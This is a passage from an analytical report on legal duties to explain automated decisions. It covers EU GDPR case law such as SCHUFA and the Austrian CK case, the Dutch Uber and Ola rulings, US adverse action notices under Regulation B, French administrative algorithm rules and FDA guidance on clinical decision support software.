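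This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court used the recital to interpret a binding article and inferred what counts as meaningful information from what the person needs to do with it. It did not discuss the drafting history, on which Wachter and colleagues had relied. It also paraphrased the recital as giving a right to an explanation "of that decision", leaving out the words "after such assessment", and so did not address the ambiguity they create. The judges quoted with approval the Working Party's guidelines on the need for simple explanations, but did not mention that in the same guidelines the Working Party had denied that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

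The Court was clearer about what is not enough than about what the explanation must contain. A company can't satisfy the duty merely by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list therefore looks poorly suited to CK's needs, at least as an explanation. The result may be different for the refused loan applicant, because nothing in the judgment suggests that a formula with two inputs would be unintelligible.

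A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. A counterfactual could help CK even if it involved data she can't change. If she learned that a different date of birth would have got her the phone contract, she would have grounds to contest the refusal.

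The words "actually applied" are hard to apply to neural networks. A post-hoc explanation based on a substitute formula describes a procedure that the lender did not apply, and the Court did not address how closely the two must match. A counterfactual partly avoids this problem because the lender can rerun the real network with altered data and see whether the result changes. But the applicant learns only about the change the lender tested, not how the network weighed everything else.

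The judges held that if the agency had withheld the profile it actually supplied to the phone operator, CK could obtain it under her general right of access. They also required the agency to explain how it had arrived at that profile, including why the result contradicted the one it had sent her.

The Court settled that people can ask for reasons for their own results, but it did not settle how much detail they should get. It neither adopted nor rejected the expert's requirement that CK see the value assigned to her for each factor. It left the Vienna court to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough.

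The judgment came eight years and ten months after the GDPR's adoption in April 2016, and almost seven years after companies had to start complying. CK had won her case in 2019 but waited more than five years to learn what information she was entitled to. Some of the delay arose because the Court of Justice suspended her case for 14 months while it dealt with SCHUFA and the follow-up. But most of it came from the way questions of EU law reach the Court. Someone has to request information, complain about the answer and go to a national court, and that court has to decide to refer the question.

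### Trade secrets

Companies had relied on trade secrecy at every stage of these disputes. An Austrian provision supported them by denying people access to their data, as a rule, if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of conflicts between secrecy and access in advance.

The Court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. Recital 63 mentions them as a limit on access, but adds that the result should not be a refusal to provide all information. The Court therefore ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal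 data. Under this procedure, the expert's list of a year's scores would have to go to the authority or court first, and CK might never see it.

This procedure partly addresses the Vienna court's concern about false explanations. CK may be unable to check the agency's account herself, but a judge with access to the underlying material can compare the two. But the protection depends on how well the authority or court does the checking. The Vienna judges had needed an outside expert to tell them what information to ask for, and the German authority that heard OQ's complaint had sided with SCHUFA.

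The ruling on formulas also partly eases the conflict between explanation and trade secrecy, because a company can often meet its duty to explain a result plainly without publishing its model. It is harder to argue that one sentence about a missed payment would reveal trade secrets.

### Uber and Ola

Dutch judges had reached similar conclusions almost two years earlier, without referring questions to the Court of Justice. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

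One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, the kind of review the Working Party had said should not count. Uber therefore had to explain the decisions. When it failed to comply fully, the Amsterdam District Court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties.

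In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how the companies managed their work from day to day. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it used automated decisions to set pay, and Ola to explain the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate rides. In 2021, the District Court had already ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind its automatic deductions from drivers' pay and the role of each, so that drivers could understand the deductions and check whether they were correct and lawful. This order was more specific than anything the Court of Justice later required.

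The appeal court ruled that trade secrecy did not justify withholding the explanations. It also rejected the companies' claim that the drivers were abusing the right of access by using it to gather evidence for a labour dispute.

The Amsterdam and Luxembourg rulings deal with two ways of avoiding Article 22. Uber put a person between its software and the driver, and the Dutch court asked whether that person had really decided anything. SCHUFA scored the borrower but left the lending decision to a bank, and the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. After *SCHUFA*, OQ does not need to know how the bank reached its decision in her case, as long as banks generally follow the score.

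### What companies answer

CK and the drivers had lawyers and time for years of litigation, but most people who want to know how a company's software has treated them just write to the company. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), Jacob Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Ulrik Franke had customers ask seven Swedish insurers, which covered 90–95% of the country's home insurance market, how they set premiums. The answers varied widely. Some listed factors, some gave examples and some described the logic of the pricing. The researchers judged that at least three answers had probably come too late to comply with the GDPR.

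Dexe, Franke, Kasia Söderlund and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022). Volunteers sent requests to their own insurers, 26 companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The researchers again found gaps in the replies. They also pointed out that differences between the language versions of "meaningful information" could lead companies to interpret it differently. The Court of Justice combined the versions three years later.

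Both studies are small, cover one industry and predate the 2025 ruling. Insurers can also argue that setting a price does not affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, an argument that is not open to a lender refusing a loan. So a reply with little information is not necessarily unlawful. But the variation still matters, because customers with the same question and the same legal right received quite different kinds of answer depending on their insurer.

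In her doctoral thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, Söderlund (2025) concludes that information for individuals remains relevant but is too limited to make AI systems lawful and safe. She puts more weight on the information that authorities can demand, if they have the resources and independence to use it. The court cases support her first point better than her second. CK got little from her own request, but she also got little from an authority's order in her favour, because the city responsible for enforcing it accepted the agency's word.

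A company can also change its system instead of improving its answers. In 2025, eleven years after successfully defending the secrecy of its formula, SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria. People can add up the points themselves, which makes the score close to an interpretable model.

### Reform in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow Court of Justice rulings made since 2021. They may still consider those rulings. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records.

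In return, the Act requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British legislators put the information requirement in the binding text, whereas the EU's had put "specific information" and an explanation in a recital. But the British provision does not use the word "explanation", and "information about" a decision could mean anything from a notice that software made it to a full set of reasons.

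The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This puts the test from the Uber case into statute but doesn't specify what counts as "meaningful". Ministers can specify that by regulation. In the EU, mainly regulators and judges have decided it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is still reforming its rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical briefing from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposal would instead list the situations in which such decisions are allowed. The exceptions would be much the same, but the proposal clarifies that a company could rely on the contract exception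 even if a human could have made the decision.

An early Council compromise text dropped the change to Article 22, to the relief of the digital rights network EDRi (*The Digital Omnibus*). An amendment to Article 22 was back by 22 June, when officials circulated the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The draft appears to restore the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it keeps the Commission's point about contracts. A phone operator could then defend automatic refusals more easily. It would still have to explain them, because none of the GDPR changes that the presidency lists in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) alters the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

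The proposed limits on access requests could matter more to people who want explanations. The Commission wanted to let companies charge for or refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Read broadly, this would revive the argument that Uber and Ola lost in Amsterdam. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reported that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken employees' data rights. Turki also recalled that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their data rights.

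The June draft seems to narrow this ground for refusal to cases in which the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as when someone tries to provoke a refusal to claim compensation. Member states also argued over how much a company should have to prove, with some wanting to require only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The Council of the EU's presidency warned that this standard would affect people's ability to use their rights, depart from recent case law and lead to more disputes.

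The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. The 2016 wording remains in force until the two agree on a text.

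## What happens when a law asks for specific reasons instead of an explanation?

The United States began requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit almost two decades before European law first mentioned the "logic involved". Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

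The duty applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell her that her score was too low.

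These rules avoid two of the disputes that occupied European courts. Regulation B covers decisions by loan officers as well as by software, so a lender cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by putting an employee between the score and the customer, as Uber did with its drivers. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that relies on a credit agency's score must also give reasons for its own refusal, rather than just pass on the factors that lowered the score.

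### How lenders turn a score into reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both suited to scorecards that award points for each factor. In the first, the lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then finds the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages for all applicants instead. The CFPB also accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results.

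The two methods can produce different lists, just as a change of baseline reversed the reasons for the refused loan. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) contains a similar case, in which revolving credit, such as card debt, became the largest contributor to the shortfall when the comparison was with passing applicants whose late-payment histories were more alike. "Principal reasons" is therefore ambiguous too, and the commentary does not require lenders to tell applicants whom they were compared with.

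The CFPB advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful", though it sets no fixed number. It also lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the lender scored the age of the applicant's car, it must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan, but it need not disclose whether the car was too old or too new.

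Requiring only specific reasons spares lenders most of the conflict with trade secrecy that delayed CK's case in Austria, because naming a factor reveals neither its weight nor the formula. But the applicant learns only which factors counted against her, not how far she fell short.

A machine-learning model may have no table of points to compare, so lenders need another way to divide up the score. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method starts with an approved applicant's profile and switches its factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each switch changes the predicted risk. The effect of a switch can depend on which others came before it, so the method averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest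 averages become the reasons in the notice.

### Vague reasons and complex models

Regulation B has sample forms where lenders can tick common reasons, and some lenders ticked whatever was closest. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors' finance company had not met its duty by ticking "credit references are insufficient". The regulation now gives a similar example. A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", because leaving out "bank" would mislead an applicant with good references from shops.

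By 2022 lenders were using models that they might not understand themselves. In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB refused to accept this as a defence. Lenders must not use a model for credit decisions if it is so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders must be able to validate any post-hoc explanation they use, and warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. The EU's Working Party had also rejected complexity as an excuse, but it had not gone that far.

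The CFPB's second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. Suppose a model marks an applicant down for her profession. The lender may think of this as a prediction about her earnings, but "insufficient projected income" would probably be an unlawful answer because it leaves out what the model used. A card company that cuts someone's limit because of where she shops can't simply write "purchasing history". It would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. This example resembles a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of cutting limits for customers who used pawn shops and nightclubs.

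The CFPB wrote "likely" in both of its examples, so it did not draw an exact line between specific and vague reasons. But lenders already knew they had to give specific reasons, and the agency could clarify how specific by adding examples. Meanwhile, European lawyers were still arguing over whether a refused applicant had any right to reasons.

### What still stands in 2026

In May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew both circulars as part of a group of 67 guidance documents, by the count of the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency objected in general terms that much of its guidance went beyond the statutes and burdened companies, but it did not identify an error in either circular. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

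The duty survived because the withdrawn circulars had only interpreted it. The statute, Regulation B's notice requirement and the commentary remain in force, including the requirement that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A lender with an inscrutable model can now argue that the 2022 reading was wrong, but it would have to explain how it can accurately describe factors it doesn't know. Enforcement is weaker, because the CFPB said in the same notice that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require, leaving more to states, other federal regulators and private lawsuits. NCLC has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

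A change elsewhere in Regulation B may matter more to applicants. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect in July, removed the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately hurt, for example, women or Black borrowers, even if the lender had not intended this. The agency now reads the Act as covering such a factor only if the lender designed or applied it as a deliberate proxy. Applicants will still receive reasons, but they will have weaker grounds to sue over a suspicious one. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

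Bank supervisors are still concerned about proxies. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Accurate reasons that do not help

Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must give their reasons will avoid shameful ones. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to catch mistakes, but even an accurate list of reasons can do little to help them.

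*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a hypothetical lending model that favours applicants whose email address contains their name. The real connection might be with employment, if people with jobs tend to have such addresses. The lender would then have to tell a rejected applicant "your name was not part of your email address". That reason is specific, but she is unlikely to guess that the underlying problem was her employment status, and she might just open a new email account.

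A notice can also leave out the reason that would have helped most. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) applies the Wells Fargo method to an invented applicant with four problems. Late payments add 3 to her risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy card use add 4, but only in combination. The method assigns all 4 points to whichever of these two it switches second, so each gets 2 on average. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the card-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

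Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would change the result isn't a complete solution. If a lender applies the same penalty for having either or both of two problems, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing one, so this ranking would give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between rankings depends on the purpose of the notice, which cannot be determined from the legal requirement of accuracy.

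*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives a related example based on US housing rules, in which an applicant's family assets and her ownership of property each disqualify her. An explanation that mentions only her assets is correct, but she could reduce them and be refused again. Regulation B handles this case better than a duty to give "a reason" would, because it doesn't allow a lender to omit any principal reason.

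All of these examples are constructed, so they show how a lawful notice can fail to help its reader, but not how often real ones do. Although the duty is fifty years old, there is little direct evidence about what refused applicants understand or do next. The case for the notices rests more on what they stop lenders from doing, such as refusing someone without saying why, than on any measured benefit to borrowers.

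### France names the contents of an explanation

French legislators also specified, in much more detail, what people should receive, but only from public authorities. Under the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, an authority that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the authority must disclose the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them. Larger authorities must also publish the rules behind their main decision-making algorithms. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act covers decisions in which software only assisted an official.

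A decree of March 2017 lists what the authority must provide on request, in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation
- the operations that the processing carried out

The third item goes beyond anything in Regulation B and resembles what the court's expert wanted for CK in the Austrian phone case. The intelligibility requirement also mattered. In the month the Act passed, a pupils' association that had requested the source code of the university admissions system received a paper printout in the post from the education ministry.

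In 2018 the French Parliament used the GDPR's exception for national laws to allow fully automated decisions in much of the administration. A group of senators objected that an authority using a self-learning algorithm might not know what rules it was applying. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect, upheld the law because of its safeguards (decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018).

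One of these, already in the bill, requires an authority to keep control of the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing worked in her case. The Council concluded from this that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

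The final condition makes this narrower than a ban on machine learning. An authority can train a neural network, fix its rules and then use it, or retrain it and approve each new version. It can also use a self-revising system to advise an official who makes the decision. A fixed network must still meet the duty to explain in detail, which is probably the greater obstacle. The Council did not say how much detail is enough, so some of the old uncertainty about "explain" remained even in France.

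The Council ruled that an authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. This is stricter than the later approach of the Court of Justice, which left such conflicts to be weighed case by case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has also been void if the authority does not tell the person about the algorithm, so she has a remedy even if she never obtains the explanation.

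The contents of the disclosure were hard to dispute, so people argued instead about which decisions the duty covered. Universities rank applicants who apply through the national admissions platform, Parcoursup, and some use software to do it. Parliament wanted to keep teachers' deliberations confidential, so in March 2018 it exempted these rankings from the 2016 duties. Rejected applicants could still ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for their own result. A students' union challenged the exemption, and in April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld it on the condition that, after each admissions round, every university publish its criteria and state how far it used an algorithm to apply them.

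The limits on fully automated decisions also offer little protection against scoring by the family benefits agency, CNAF. The agency scores households to choose which ones to inspect for overpayments, but an official decides afterwards whether to change their benefits. CNAF can argue that choosing whom to inspect is not a decision about an individual at all. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, used access requests to obtain the source code of two superseded versions of the scoring system and published it in November 2023. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

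## How did one phrase decide which medical software the FDA regulates?

US medical device law lets developers of some software avoid regulation by providing explanations, which the GDPR, US credit law and French administrative law require. Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness. The 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without the clearance or approval that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many devices.

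For the exclusion to apply, the developer must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

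The first criterion keeps software that reads scans or heart traces under FDA oversight, even if the developer explains it clearly. Whether the FDA regulates much of the remaining software depends on the fourth criterion. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2017) described this criterion as the "lynchpin" of the FDA's analysis, and another firm, Holland & Knight (2017), called it vague.

The phrase is also ambiguous. The "basis" for a recommendation could be the medical evidence behind it, the patient's data, or the calculation that connects the two. Reviewing the basis could mean reproducing the result or just reading an account of it. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, so it does not directly depend on whether doctors review anything in practice.

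### Four versions of the test

The FDA has interpreted the criteria in guidance, which does not bind developers. They can meet the fourth criterion in a way the guidance doesn't describe, as long as doctors can still review the basis for the software's recommendations.

The agency published two drafts, the FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017) and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). The final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), appeared in September 2022, almost six years after the Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced it on 6 January 2026, with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommended that developers give doctors the following information:

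| Version | Inputs | Logic | Data and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | List them | Explain the rationale, so that the user can reach the same recommendation alone | Identify the supporting sources, which should be public |
| 2019 draft | List them | Describe the logic or rationale in plain language | Describe the data used to develop the algorithm, and make the sources available to the user |
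| 2022 final | List them, with their relevance, how to obtain them and the data quality needed | Summarise the logic or methods | Describe the data and the results of clinical validation studies, so that the user can judge whether they apply to her patients |
| 2026 final | As in 2022 | Summarise the general approach, which could include the logic or methods | As in 2022 |

In its 2017 draft guidance, the FDA expected doctors to be able to reach the software's recommendation on their own. It also thought a doctor could not independently evaluate advice based on non-public information. Software that matched a patient's diagnosis to published treatment guidelines would be exempt from regulation as a device, while software that used an undisclosed algorithm to choose a type of blood pressure drug would not.

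This is a possible reading of "independently", since a doctor who can reach the answer alone doesn't need to rely on the software. But it demands more than a review, because a doctor can often judge a colleague's reasoning about a difficult case even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. The test would also have excluded most machine learning, which developers often use to find patterns that people would miss.

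Critics objected to this test and to the demand for public sources, and the FDA dropped both in 2019, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). Developers could now use unpublished sources if they shared them with doctors in an understandable form. They still had to describe the algorithm's logic, even if it was complex or proprietary. The FDA also acknowledged that machine-learning software could qualify.

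At least one group outside industry also found the draft unclear. The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, asked the FDA in *NCHR Comments FDA’s Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* to clarify what information developers had to provide.

The 2022 guidance was clearer but asked for much more. Developers now had to supply evidence that the software worked, as well as a description of how it worked. The FDA also wanted the software to tell doctors about missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. One of its examples was software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer has trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA said this software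 would fail the fourth criterion because doctors could not tell:

- which information from the patient's records and the radiologist's report it considered
- whether the developer had tested it on separate data, and how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity
- which variables had most influenced the recommendation.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wrote in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, that the 2022 disclosures seemed "virtually impossible to meet". They also found it unclear how developers could tell doctors enough without revealing proprietary information.

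The complaint seems overstated for simpler software. The FDA did not ask for source code, and it gave examples of software that would pass. One uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, shows how the patient compares with similar people, and warns about days with missing data. The complaint is more plausible for a complex model, whose developer may not know which variables mattered most for a particular patient.

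In 2026 the FDA kept most of the list but relaxed the part about logic. A developer can now describe its "general approach" in as much detail as suits the user, and the description can include the logic but doesn't have to. The FDA also advised developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading doctors. Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Doctors may benefit too, since few will read a long technical document between patients, but a developer could use the new wording to justify saying very little.

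### A cardiovascular risk score

The test in the 2017 draft implied that software estimating a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event would be exempt if doctors could calculate the score themselves from a published formula, but would be a device if the score came from a proprietary neural network. The draft itself did not include this example.

In the 2019 draft, the FDA described a machine-learning algorithm that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes at higher risk of cardiovascular events after surgery. The software was a device if the developer did not explain its logic and inputs, but not if the developer explained them along with the criteria for risk. This example was hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the FDA said that software that helps "predict risk of a disease" could not be exempt because it did more than support or provide recommendations.

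In its 2022 guidance, the FDA removed the inconsistency by counting any risk score for a specific disease as a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output". Software that produced such a score failed the third criterion and was therefore a device, even if its developer explained it perfectly.

In January 2026 the FDA deleted the statement about risk scores. It now gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result, but it does not say that this software meets the third criterion. The FDA still considers that software fails this criterion if it gives a specific output or directive. However, under a policy called enforcement discretion, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements.

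Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, describes software that gives a single recommendation as now able to count as "non-device". The law firm Covington more accurately points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. The immediate result for the developer is the same either way, but Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need to.

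The FDA has also left the limits of this policy unclear. Covington notes that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". That condition makes sense for a recommended drug but is harder to apply to a risk score, which isn't a choice between options. The FDA would still regulate the cardiovascular software if it used genetic data with no established relevance, or if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger ask what longer period would be acceptable. Another FDA example, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, suggests that 90 days is long enough, but periods between 24 hours and 90 days remain unclear.

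None of this relaxes the fourth criterion. The developer of the risk score still has to enable doctors to review the basis for it.

### Too little time to review

Neither draft treated lack of time as a reason to fail the fourth criterion. In 2017 the FDA listed as exempt some software that suggests how much to increase the oxygen for a patient on a ventilator. In 2019 it said that software meeting all four criteria was exempt even in critical situations, and one of its examples was software that calculates fluids for patients with burns. But it also limited the third criterion to software that would not trigger immediate or near-term action, a first step towards considering urgency.

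The 2022 guidance excluded software for urgent decisions under both criteria. Under the fourth, the FDA reasoned that a doctor would probably not have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Under the third, it cited automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The FDA argued that people are more prone to this bias when they are in a hurry or the software gives them one answer instead of several.

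Software that warns doctors of a stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was therefore a device. MedTech Dive reported that some companies welcomed the clear answer, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software.

In January 2026 the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion and dropped the argument about single answers. It also deleted most references to urgency under the third criterion, and a correction on 29 January removed wording it had missed. The time limit was already part of the fourth criterion in 2022, although Covington describes it as new. These changes have little practical effect because software for urgent decisions remains a device. The FDA still has not specified how little time makes a decision urgent.

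Automation bias fits better under the fourth criterion, the only one that mentions relying on the software. But the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 conference paper, published by an aeronautics institute. Cooley objects that this evidence is old and comes from another field, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The FDA may still be right about doctors, but one paper is weak support for a rule that decides whether a sepsis alert needs regulatory review.

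Automation bias also casts doubt on the exclusion. The Act treats software as safer if doctors can review the basis for its advice, but a doctor may follow the advice without reading the explanation, or read it and defer to the software anyway. Clinical experiments could test whether explanations reduce this problem, but the FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations.

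### Did the FDA go beyond the statute?

On 6 February 2023, the CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers, medical societies and patient groups, asked the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. The coalition argued that the guidance went beyond Congress's definition of exempt software, according to *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* in Healthcare IT News. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the coalition accused the agency of an "end run around" the Act. The coalition believed Congress had meant to exempt software that lets doctors see how it reached its conclusion.

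That June, the coalition was still pressing its case in a letter to the FDA's commissioner (McCarty, 2023, *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*). A month later, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition, arguing that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The coalition has a good argument about the third criterion. The Act refers to "recommendations" about diagnosis and treatment and doesn't mention lists, risk scores or urgency. Covington suggests that the FDA relied heavily on the plural, and says many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. The plural is weak evidence for the FDA's reading, because software that gives each patient's doctor one recommendation still provides recommendations.

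The Act separately lets the health secretary return excluded software to FDA oversight, after notice and public comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Congress evidently expected that some software meeting all four criteria might be dangerous, which makes it harder to justify reading extra safety conditions into the third criterion.

The FDA has a better case on the fourth, because a doctor who has to act within seconds can't independently review much, whatever the developer has disclosed. The request for validation results is more debatable, since the basis for a recommendation is arguably the evidence and reasoning behind it, not a study of the finished software's accuracy. It is still reasonable to count accuracy as part of the basis for a machine-learning model's recommendation, because accuracy on past patients is often the main reason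 to believe it.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said the January 2026 revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether the agency has now put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety. They worry especially about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

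The change for risk scores is substantial, although most of the FDA's policies remain in the text and Covington sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation. In 2022 the developer of the cardiovascular software had to satisfy the FDA before selling it. Now the developer can go ahead if it judges that the software meets the conditions, and the doctor may be the first outsider to look at the validation data. The disclosures under the fourth criterion therefore matter more, but the FDA loosened the requirements for them in the same document.

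### Can an opaque model qualify through documentation?

Suppose the cardiovascular score comes from a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow. Its developer lists the inputs, describes the patients in the training data and reports the network's accuracy for different groups. A doctor can use this information to judge whether the score is generally reliable for patients like hers, but not to find out why this patient's score is high.

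The 2017 draft would have ruled this network out. Under the 2019 draft, the outcome would have depended on whether the developer could explain the "logic", and the FDA did not say how detailed that explanation had to be. The looser 2026 wording makes it easier for an opaque model to qualify. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer might name.

But general documentation is probably still not enough. The FDA kept the mammogram example in 2026, and one of the faults it found was that doctors could not see the key variables behind each recommendation. It also wants software to provide relevant information about the individual patient. It would be risky to assume that a model with excellent documentation but no list of key variables would pass, although a developer could argue that it would because the FDA based its conclusion on all three faults "taken together".

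The developer could generate the list with a post-hoc method. The FDA does not say how closely such a list must match how the network actually works. US credit regulators had warned lenders in 2022 that they must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, but the CDS guidance contains no similar requirement. A doctor might therefore review a plausible list of reasons that did not affect the network's output, and the software could still appear to satisfy the fourth criterion.

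Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, but the FDA reviews a new drug's trials before doctors can prescribe it. The exclusion removes that kind of check, so the comparison with drugs doesn't show that good validation should be enough to exclude an opaque model. An opaque model with strong evidence can still go through the device process, where the FDA examines that evidence and its 2024 transparency principles for machine-learning devices apply. This seems a better route for a model whose recommendations doctors can trust only because of its test results.

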